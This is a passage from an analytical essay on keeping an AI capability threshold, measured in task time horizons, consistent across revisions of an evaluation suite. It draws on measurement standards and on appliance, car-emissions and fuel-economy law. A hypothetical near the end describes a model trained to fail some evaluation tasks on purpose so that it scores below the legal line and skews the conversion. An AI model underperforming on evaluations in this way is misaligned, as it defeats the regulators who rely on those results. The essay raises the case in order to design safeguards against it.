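The 21% is an average over all the links the regulator might have obtained, but the regulator has only one. If that link lengthens results by one standard error, the 16-hour model has a 46% chance of a result above the line. If it shortens them by one standard error, the chance is about 1%. Of ten such models, one or two would land above the line by chance with an accurate link, four or five with the lengthening link, and probably none with the shortening link.

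More testing reduces only the measurement error. The table gives the chance that the 16-hour model gets a result above 24 hours.

| Measurement error | With an accurate link | With a linking error of 0.54 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 doublings | 13% | 21% |
| Half as large | 1% | 16% |
| None | 0% | 14% |

Halving the measurement error would take about four times as many independent tasks and lower the chance of a wrong result only from 21% to 16%. A second laboratory would not help much either if it used the same official link, because it would repeat the same error, and the two laboratories' agreement would not show whether the link was right.

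In practice, the two errors are harder to separate. METR calculates each model's interval separately, by randomly redrawing task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. But all the models attempt the same tasks, so if the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, all their horizons get longer. Some of the uncertainty in each model's interval is therefore shared, and a regulator that added a linking error to it might count part of it twice. A better method would use each redraw of the tasks for all the models, and recalculate the link and every horizon from it.

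### Decision rules

Laboratories have long had to decide whether an uncertain measurement is within a legal limit. The standard guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), an intergovernmental body that harmonises measurement rules. The guide describes several decision rules, which specify how uncertainty affects the verdict.

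Under the simplest rule, called simple acceptance or shared risk, the laboratory compares the result with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. If the result is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%, so laboratories usually also cap the uncertainty. In one OIML example, an inspector checking a measuring instrument may use simple acceptance only if two standard deviations of uncertainty are at most a third of the instrument's permitted error. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the UK body that accredits laboratories, has an appendix on why simple acceptance alone is not a valid decision rule.

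An AI regulator would struggle to meet such a cap. Suppose the cap limited two standard deviations to a factor of 1.5 in hours. After four revisions, two standard deviations of linking error alone would be a factor of 2.1, so the regulator could not use simple acceptance until it improved the link.

Some electrical testing laboratories instead tightly control their instruments, temperature, procedures and staff competence, and then treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible. A regulator could likewise standardise its computers and agent software, but this would not reduce the error from the choice of anchor tasks.

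The other main approach is a guard band, which moves the decision point away from the legal limit. OIML's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h, enforced with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or more. A guard band can also make it harder to pass. Under ISO 14253-1, an international standard for manufactured parts, the default is to accept a part only if its measurement is at least two standard deviations inside the limit. An accepted part then has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the limit.

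To apply this to time horizons, let L be the legal line, m the measured horizon and u the total error in doublings. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the regulator knew little about the model beforehand, then

probability that the model is below the line = Φ((log₂ L − log₂ m)/u)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a model that measures 30 hours, the probability that its true horizon is below 24 hours is 33% with both errors, or 26% with measurement error alone.

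### The range where neither side can prove its case

For one-sided 95% confidence that a model is above or below the 24-hour line, its result has to be at least 1.64 standard deviations from the line. With a total error of 0.74 doublings, that is a factor of 2.3. A result below about 10 hours therefore shows that the model is under the line, a result above about 56 hours shows that it is over, and a result in between shows neither. The table gives this inconclusive range under different assumptions, and the time the best models would take to cross it if their horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months.

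| Sources of error | Range that proves neither | Time for the best models to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error only (0.51 doublings) | 13 to 43 hours | 6.0 months |
| Plus the linking error after one revision | 12 to 46 hours | 6.8 months |
| Plus the linking error after four revisions | 10 to 56 hours | 8.8 months |
| Measurement error as large as Claude Opus 4.6's, plus the linking error after four revisions | 7 to 82 hours | 12.7 months |

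In the third case, the regulator would be unable to prove for almost nine months whether the law covered the world's most capable model. The linking error accounts for nearly three of those months. If each version of the suite lasts about seven months, the regulator would have to revise the suite again before the best models left the range.

The last row treats Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours as symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The measurement error is so large that the linking error adds less than two months, so this regulator should add long tasks before it spends much on a better link. This case may not be unusual. The title of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues describes the models' capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

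These ranges are somewhat too narrow, because the multiplier of 1.64 is right only if the regulator knows the size of its errors exactly. In another of OIML's examples, a laboratory that tests farm animals for the steroid nandrolone estimates its error from only ten samples, so it uses a multiplier of 1.83. A regulator that estimated its linking error from a few anchors would also need a larger multiplier.

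A guard band also gives little protection against bias. OIML assumes that the laboratory has corrected for every significant systematic error it knows of, but it can't correct for a leak it hasn't detected. In the last section's example, leaked material made the anchors 0.1 logits easier at each revision, so after four revisions, horizons were 1.74 times too long. A model exactly on the 24-hour line would then have a 28% chance of a measured horizon above 56 hours, instead of the intended 5%.

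### Who bears the doubt

OIML defines the consumer's risk as the chance of accepting an item that breaks the limit, and the producer's risk as the chance of rejecting an item that meets it. Under an AI law, the public bears the consumer's risk and the developer bears the producer's risk. For a given amount of uncertainty, a guard band that reduces one risk increases the other. The table compares three rules for the 24-hour line, using the total error of 0.74 doublings.

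| Decision rule | Review required from | Chance of review, true horizon of 16 hours | Chance of review, true horizon of 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must show that the model is below the line | 10 hours | 80% | Over 99% |
| Simple acceptance | 24 hours | 21% | 84% |
| The regulator must show that the model is above the line | 56 hours | 1% | 26% |

The choice between them should probably depend on what happens to a model above the line. A speeding ticket is a punishment, so the police give drivers the benefit of the doubt. An unnecessary safety review delays the developer and costs it some money, whereas a missed one puts an unreviewed model into use. There is therefore a decent case for resolving doubt against the developer. If the law instead banned models above the line or punished their developers, the speeding rule would be more appropriate.

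Developers could object to a guard band that is wider because of the regulator's poor link. They can reduce measurement error by paying for more tests, but they cannot reduce linking error. One compromise is to base the guard band on measurement error alone, so that reviews start at 13 hours instead of 10. The public, which cannot reduce linking error either, would then bear the risk of a bad link.

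The number of wrong decisions also depends on how many models are close to the line. OIML gives a similar example of a factory where 10% of the resistors a machine makes are outside the permitted range. With a small guard band, the factory rejects 16 of every 100 resistors, and 7 of those 16 are within that range. Most of the mistakes involve resistors near the limits.

Suppose the AI models a regulator tests have a median horizon of 24 hours and a standard deviation of two doublings. With measurement error alone, 32% of them would get results that could not prove whether they were above or below the legal line. Adding the linking error from four revisions of the task suite would raise that share to 43%. It could be higher if developers designed models to stay just under the line.

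### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish the linking error with each result, as the OECD does for PISA. A regulator could report that two of its five models are above the line, but that the number would range from one to four if the link were off by one standard error.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend showing two plots alongside time horizons, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. One plots each task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes humans, and the other shows each model's chance of success at every task length. Together they would let outsiders see whether the relation between human time and difficulty had changed near the legal line. Publishing all this would also help developers challenge their classifications in court, but a regulator that concealed its linking error would probably have to disclose it in court anyway.

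Retesting can remove some of the linking error. In the nandrolone example, a sample above the decision limit is only suspect, and the laboratory then runs a confirmation test. A regulator could similarly retest each model whose result falls in the doubtful range, using version 1, where the line needs no conversion. Suppose version 1 has a larger measurement error of 0.7 doublings because it has fewer long tasks. Averaging the two results, weighted by their precision, gives an error of 0.51 doublings, the same as version 5 would have with a perfect link.

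This works only if the old tasks are still private and still run. It also takes time, and METR does not manage to test every important model even once. In mid-2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its results page as recent models without a time horizon, citing limited capacity.

The regulator should retest every model in the doubtful range, on either side of the line, and combine all the results. Retesting only when developers appeal would favour developers. A model exactly on the line has an even chance of scoring below it on each test. If each test used fresh tasks and the developer could stop at the first result below the line, the chance of getting one would be 75% within two tests and 88% within three, even with a perfect link between versions.

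A safety margin that grows with the linking error changes how strict the law is at each revision, although nobody has decided that it should change. If the developer must prove that its model is below the line, reviews start at 13 hours on version 1, 12 hours after one revision and 10 hours after four, so the law becomes stricter. If the regulator must prove that the model is above the line, the starting point rises from 43 hours to 56, and the law becomes looser. A fixed margin avoids this, but it gives less protection as the linking error grows.

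Tiered duties make a wrong classification less serious. Developers might have no duty for models below 10 hours, have to notify the regulator and accept a retest between 10 and 56 hours, and have to undergo a full review above that. A 16-hour model would then face an unnecessary full review about 1% of the time, instead of 21% under simple acceptance. But a 40-hour model would face only the lighter duty about 74% of the time, unless the retest settled its classification, so the lighter duty has to be useful on its own.

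Finally, the regulator can calculate and publish the link itself, and not only the linking method, before it scores any current model against the line. But a good link also needs results from new models. The regulator could give its analysts the passes and failures without the models' names, and withhold the conversion into hours until the analysts had finished the link.

Doing this properly would delay the new version, and the old one would have to stay in force until then. At the current rate, the best models' horizons grow by about 21% a month, so the delay is a real drawback if the old version already has no tasks left that those models fail.

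### Who gains from the choice of link

Any link that shortens horizons benefits every developer whose model is slightly above the line. It affects them all alike, so they share an interest in arguing for the same changes. Developers with models far above the line have less to gain, and some might prefer a link that brought their smaller rivals under the law too.

Much of the argument would be about which anchor tasks to keep. A developer can say that the regulator should drop an anchor that has become much easier, because it leaked, but keep one that has become harder, because it is sound. Either claim may be true, but a regulator that accepts only claims of this kind shortens every horizon.

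Removing anchors selectively can change a model's result substantially even when all the anchors are sound. Suppose the regulator has 20 sound anchors, and the shifts they imply differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.6 logits. Dropping the four with the largest shifts lowers the average by about 0.2 logits, which would turn a result of 28 hours into 21. Dropping the four with the smallest shifts instead would turn a result of 20 hours into 26. A regulator under pressure to exempt one model, or to catch another, could move the model across the legal line by choosing which four anchors to drop, and could offer a plausible reason for dropping each one.

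A change in the scoring rules could also shift the scale. Until 2015, PISA counted questions that students left unanswered at the end of a test form as wrong. The OECD then began to treat them as if they had not been part of the test. An AI regulator would face the same choice about runs that end because the agent has used up its tokens. If it stopped counting those runs as failures in a new version of the suite, horizons would probably get longer, while the opposite change would shorten them.

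Developers could also influence the link through the reference models. Suppose two of the ten reference models belong to one developer, which supplies agent software that suits the new tasks better than the old ones. If this makes the new version look one logit easier for those two models than it really is, the average over all ten moves by 0.2 logits and every model's official horizon falls by about a quarter. Using the median instead of the mean would limit this error, and so would having the regulator choose the software.

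Putting a separate body in charge of the link would help, because that body would not have to enforce the line or defend past decisions. It could publish every anchor's old and new difficulty without revealing the tasks, so outsiders could recalculate the link and see what each removal had changed. The legislature could also reduce the regulator's discretion by writing the translation method into the statute, as some laws do for other official tests.

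## How have laws kept a limit in place when the official test changed?

US federal standards limit how much energy products such as refrigerators and dishwashers may use, and the Secretary of Energy prescribes the tests that measure it. If a new test would change the measured results, the U.S. Code (2021) requires the Secretary to amend the limit in the same rulemaking. The Secretary runs the new test on a representative sample of products that only just meet the old limit, and their average result becomes the new limit.

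Suppose the limit for a refrigerator is 500 kilowatt-hours a year, and four models that just meet it use 535, 545, 555 and 565 on the new test. The new limit is 550, the average of the four. Two of the models now exceed the limit, although they were legal the day before and have not changed. The law therefore treats any model already in use that met the old limit as meeting the new one, along with later revisions of that model that use the same amount of energy. A newly designed refrigerator has to meet the new limit.

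The law also separates converting a limit to a new test from deciding how strict the limit should be. A change of test does not affect the Secretary's duty to issue new efficiency standards, so a manufacturer who sees the limit move from 500 to 550 knows that the government did not mean to relax it. However, the law does not specify how many products make a representative sample, or how close to the limit a product must be to count as just meeting it.

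### European cars

When the European Union replaced its test of cars' carbon dioxide emissions, EU law required the emissions targets to remain comparably strict. The old test, the NEDC, dated from the 1970s. By 2017, its results differed from emissions on the road by almost 40%, according to *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023). The new test, the WLTP, has a longer and more demanding driving cycle and gives higher figures for the same car. From 2020, the average new car was allowed 95 grams per kilometre on the old test, with an adjustment for the weight of each manufacturer's cars.

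Until the end of 2020, the EU converted car emissions results from the new test, the WLTP, back to the scale of the old one, the NEDC. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017), software used a car's WLTP data to simulate its emissions on the NEDC. If the software could not handle a technology, the manufacturer could run the old test physically. Laboratories also ran the old test on a random selection of cars. If a result exceeded the manufacturer's declared figure by more than 4%, a correction factor raised the average for the manufacturer's whole fleet.

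The European Commission changed part of the method's calculation four days after adopting it, to reduce the risk of errors, and had amended the regulation four times by the end of 2019. The regulation also provided for a new version of the software each September, and results from older versions stayed valid.

From 2021, the EU converted the targets instead. Leaving aside the adjustment for weight, each manufacturer's new target was

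new target = old target × (average WLTP result in 2020 / average NEDC result in 2020)

If a manufacturer had an old target of 95 and its 2020 averages were 120 on the WLTP and 100 on the NEDC, its new target would be 114.

This gave manufacturers a reason to report high WLTP figures in 2020. They could declare more than they had measured, though not less. If the manufacturer in the example declared 126 instead of 120, its target would rise to about 120, and it could go back to declaring what it measured the next year. The higher figure would not count against its 2020 target, which still depended on the NEDC. The campaign group Transport & Environment warned in *Ending the cheating* (2018) that carmakers were planning to exploit flexibilities in the new test.

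In December 2018, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* required manufacturers to report the measured values for every car registered in 2020 as well as the declared ones. They also had to use the same driving mode in the old and new tests and leave fuel-saving technologies switched on. The targets from 2025 onwards use the measured values, but those for 2021 to 2024 use the declared ones, so the safeguard did not cover those four years.

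Suarez and colleagues calculated the resulting averages for the whole EU, in grams per kilometre:

| | Cars | Vans |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 target on the old test | 95 | 147 |
| The same target converted to the new test | 110.1 | 181.1 |
| 2025 target, 15% lower | 93.6 | 153.9 |
| 2030 target, 55% lower for cars and 50% for vans | 49.5 | 90.6 |

The EU tightened its target for cars by 15% between 2020 and 2025, as the converted figure in the second row shows. Comparing only the headline targets, 95 and 93.6, would hide most of that cut.

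Converting each manufacturer's target separately protected those whose cars did relatively badly on the new test, but it also rewarded those that had exploited the old test's loopholes most. Suppose two manufacturers both average 120 on the WLTP and have an old target of 95, but one averages 96 on the NEDC and the other 104. The first gets a new target of 119 and the second 110, although their cars emit the same on the more realistic test. An AI regulator that calculated a separate line for each developer would likewise give the highest line to the developer whose models scored lowest on the old suite relative to the new one. It would also have only a handful of models to calculate each line from.

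The gap between results on the new test, WLTP, and emissions on the road has also grown. The ICCT, a research group on clean transport, found that it rose from 7.7% in 2018 to 14.1% in 2022 for combustion-engine and hybrid cars (ICCT, 2024). A conversion based on 2020 results cannot correct for this increase.

### American fuel economy

In 1975, the US Congress set out to double the fuel economy of new cars within ten years. Under the resulting law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must measure fuel economy with the test procedures of model year 1975 or with procedures that "give comparable results" (U.S. Code, *Calculation of average fuel economy*). The EPA must announce any substantial change at least 12 months before the model year in which it applies.

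In the programme's early years, each tenth of a mile per gallon by which a fleet missed the standard cost its manufacturer $5 per car, or $5 million for a fleet of a million cars. In 1979, General Motors and Ford complained that changes to the tests had made their cars look less efficient than they would have in 1975. The EPA refused to adjust the results, but a court sent the matter back to the agency. In 1985, the EPA granted each manufacturer its own credits to compensate for changes in such things as laboratory humidity, test fuel and the measurement of distance.

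Four non-profit groups then sued because the EPA had not made retroactive corrections for test changes that had made the cars' results look better. Nobody disputed that the two corrections the groups wanted would have cancelled most or all of the credits. In December 1986, the D.C. Circuit accepted one of the two corrections in *Center for Auto Safety v. Thomas*.

The court accepted the correction for mileage. A car's fuel economy improves as its engine wears in. Most test cars in 1975 had run about 4,000 miles, but from 1976 the EPA let manufacturers save money by testing some cars with up to 10,000. The EPA admitted that this eased the standard, yet it had corrected only future results. The court told the EPA to reconsider, since manufacturers "must take the bitter with the sweet." The court rejected the correction for a test method that gave cars credit for streamlined bodies. Those cars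 did use less fuel on the road, and the 1975 procedures had already included a way to credit them.

An AI regulator could use the same distinction to decide which changes in test conditions to correct for. A gain from better agent software should count, like one from a streamlined body, if the software also helps the model's ordinary users. If the regulator raises the token limit only in its own laboratory, it should correct for the gain, as with the extra mileage. The regulator would also have to follow the proper procedure for announcing such changes. GAO (1985), the audit office of Congress, found that the law required the EPA to set its test procedures by formal rule, and that the EPA would break the law if it issued changes informally without justifying each one.

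METR's improvements to its analysis mostly shortened horizons, so an AI regulator that corrected its results but not the limit, as the EPA did, would loosen the law. The appliance method avoids this by moving the limit along with the results. If a correction shortens the horizons of models near a 40-hour limit by 20%, the limit moves to 32 hours and the same models stay above it.

According to ELR's *Center for Auto Safety v. Thomas* (1988), the full court later split evenly on whether the groups were entitled to sue, which left the ruling in force. The split came nine years after the first complaints. If each version of an AI task suite lasted seven months, a dispute of that length would span about 15 versions.

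### A conversion based on ten cars

In a more recent case, a conversion factor failed in court. American test fuel used to contain no ethanol, and the EPA wanted to switch to fuel with 10% ethanol, which holds less energy. To keep results comparable with those from 1975, it needed a factor for how much a car's fuel economy changes with the energy in its fuel. A factor of 1 means that 1% less energy gives 1% fewer miles per gallon. The EPA set the factor at 0.81, based on tests of ten cars.

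The Fifth Circuit's *Texas Corn Producers v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) annulled that factor, and with it the switch of fuel for fuel economy tests. Farm and fuel groups had argued that 0.81 was too low, which would have made the standard about half a percent stricter without any decision to tighten it. Their evidence will sound familiar to anyone who has tried to choose reference models:

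- The ten cars gave individual factors from 0.44 to 1.05, and the EPA itself had once advised testing at least 75 to 100.
- The cars dated from 2013 to 2016, and manufacturers had already replaced many of their engines.
- The EPA had dropped the car with the highest factor and kept the one with the lowest, which had shown a fault during testing. Reversing those two choices would have raised the average to 0.90.
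- Manufacturers' own data on 95 newer cars pointed to a factor much closer to 1.

One commenter calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 1.20 for the true average. That seems too wide. For ten values between 0.44 and 1.05, the usual formula gives a margin of error for the average of at most about 0.23 either way, so the commenter's range looks more like the spread of individual cars. But the EPA did not reply to the point about sample size. The court ruled against the EPA mainly for leaving serious objections unanswered, though the court also thought the factor was probably wrong.

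Ten reference models, the number suggested earlier for an AI suite, may therefore be defensible, but only if the regulator publishes its reasons and answers its critics. Much more would also be at stake than in the fuel case, where the parties fought over half a percent, because one standard error of an AI link with 20 anchors was 20%.

### Three ways to keep a 40-hour line

Suppose a statute sets a limit of 40 hours on version 1, and version 2 is easier, so a model that scores 40 hours on version 1 scores 50 hours on version 2. A new model scores 47 hours on version 2. The regulator can convert that result to the version 1 scale, as the EU did until 2020, and report just under 38 hours. Or it can convert the limit to the version 2 scale, as appliance law does, and compare 47 with 50. The model is below the limit either way. The two methods agree whenever the conversion is reversible, a condition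 known in test theory as the symmetry requirement.

Converting new results to version 1 hours keeps the number in the statute fixed, but every published horizon is then in the hours of a suite that the regulator has retired. Developers also have to trust a calculation to know whether their models are within the limit. The EU's random physical tests are worth copying. The regulator could rerun some models on version 1 each year and compare the results with the converted ones. It could not require the two to match within 4%, because measurement error alone can change a horizon by far more.

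Converting the limit requires only one new number at each revision, and a developer can compare its test result directly with the limit. The drawback is political, because raising the limit from 40 hours to 50 looks like a concession to industry, and the legislature would have to authorise the regulator to change a statutory number by formula. Publishing the conversion separately from any change in policy, as in the second row of the EU table, would help.

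The third option is for the legislature to set a new limit openly. It could look at the models' results on version 2 and decide that reviews should start at 45 hours, which would bring the 47-hour model under the law. This is the honest choice when a revision changes the mix of work, because then no single conversion keeps every model on the same side of the limit. But a legislature could hardly do this every seven months, and it would still need the conversion to tell whether 45 hours on version 2 was stricter or looser than 40 on version 1.

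For a law with a single limit, converting that limit at each routine revision of the suite seems the best of the three approaches. The legislature could then reserve the open decision for revisions that change what the suite measures.

### Could AI models take the place of refrigerators?

The appliance method seems to suit AI well because it needs only a few products near the limit. The regulator would take frozen models that scored just under 40 hours on version 1, run them on version 2, and set the new limit at their average result.

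Copying the appliance rule literally, however, would tighten the law at every revision. Suppose three models measured 34, 37 and 39 hours on version 1, and they get the same results on version 2 because it is exactly as hard. The new limit would be the geometric mean of those results, so it would fall from 40 hours to 36.6. If it fell by the same proportion at four revisions in a row, it would end up at 28 hours. Appliances largely avoid this problem if manufacturers build cheap products that barely meet the limit, but AI models will seldom be so close to it.

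The regulator can fix this by measuring how much the test has changed instead of where the models' results fall. It divides each model's new result by its old one, averages these ratios, and multiplies the old limit by the average. In the example, every ratio is 1, so the limit stays at 40. This method also lets the regulator use models above the limit, which the appliance law leaves out.

Luck causes a subtler error. Some models measure close to 40 hours on version 1 only because its tasks suited them. Suppose the models' true horizons average 10 hours with a standard deviation of two doublings, and the measurement error is half a doubling. Models that measured 40 hours on version 1 would then average about 37 hours on an equally hard version 2, because more of them had good luck than bad. The regulator could avoid this by choosing its reference models on other evidence, such as public benchmark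 scores.

Finding suitable models also depends on timing. At the current rate, the best models' time horizons rise from 35 to 45 hours in about six weeks. Smaller models will reach that range later, and the law itself may produce more of them if developers aim to stay just below the line, but those would be the worst models to rely on. Suppose a developer has trained a model with a true horizon of 60 hours to fail some of version 1's tasks, so that it measures 39. The model does not recognise the tasks in version 2, so it measures 60. If it is one of three reference models and the other two are unchanged, the average ratio is 1.15 and the line rises to 46 hours, which benefits every developer near it.

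As carmakers could in 2020, a company could gain by distorting its results in the year that sets the conversion. Using the median ratio would protect the conversion from a single model with distorted results. If several models had distorted results, the regulator would also need to keep its choice of reference models secret until it had tested them.

### Models that have already passed

The three bodies of law treat products already on the market differently. Appliance law exempts them permanently. The EU let car types approved under the old test keep their old measured results until the end of August 2018. In the fuel economy case, the court was willing to reopen past results because manufacturers knew that the law required comparability and had asked for corrections. It declined to decide whether the 12-month notice rule forbade doing so, since nobody had raised the point with the EPA.

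A permanent exemption does little harm for refrigerators, which wear out and use only slightly more energy than the new limit allows, but it could do more harm for an AI model. Suppose a model measures 38 hours on version 1, and its developer releases it without a safety review. On version 2, where the converted line is 50 hours, the same model measures 90. If the version 1 result was wrong, a permanent exemption would leave a model well above the line unreviewed for as long as anyone used it.

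A fairer rule would protect the developer from punishment for the release but require a review within a few months if the later evidence was strong. The exemption should also cover only the model as tested. Appliance law extends its exemption to revisions with the same energy use, which a laboratory can check with a routine test. Fine-tuning or new agent software can lengthen a model's time horizon considerably, so the developer should have to show that a revision has not done so.

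### Slow products and fast models

These laws are designed for products that change slowly. The U.S. Code's *Test procedures* section requires a review of each appliance test at least once every seven years and gives the public between 60 and 270 days to comment on a proposed test. American carmakers get a year's notice of a test change. At the current rate, the best AI models' time horizons would grow tenfold during that year, so a new task suite could be out of date before it came into force.

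An AI law could still give long notice of the method, so that courts could hear objections before any particular model's legal status depended on the ruling. Only the tasks and the resulting number would have to be announced at short notice.

Physical tests also have a fallback that an AI suite may lack. When the court annulled the new fuel factor, carmakers could keep using ethanol-free fuel. A laboratory can get a usable figure from both the old and the new test for any refrigerator, however efficient. If a court annulled an AI regulator's link between versions, the regulator could return to version 1 only if the old tasks still ran and had not leaked, and even then version 1 could not measure the strongest models.

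The biggest difference between cars and AI is the amount of evidence. Suarez and colleagues could base the EU's converted target for cars on 11.4 million vehicles registered in a single year. An AI regulator would have a few dozen models at most, many of them related. Its conversion would therefore resemble the American one, which was based on ten cars, and developers could challenge it on the same grounds.
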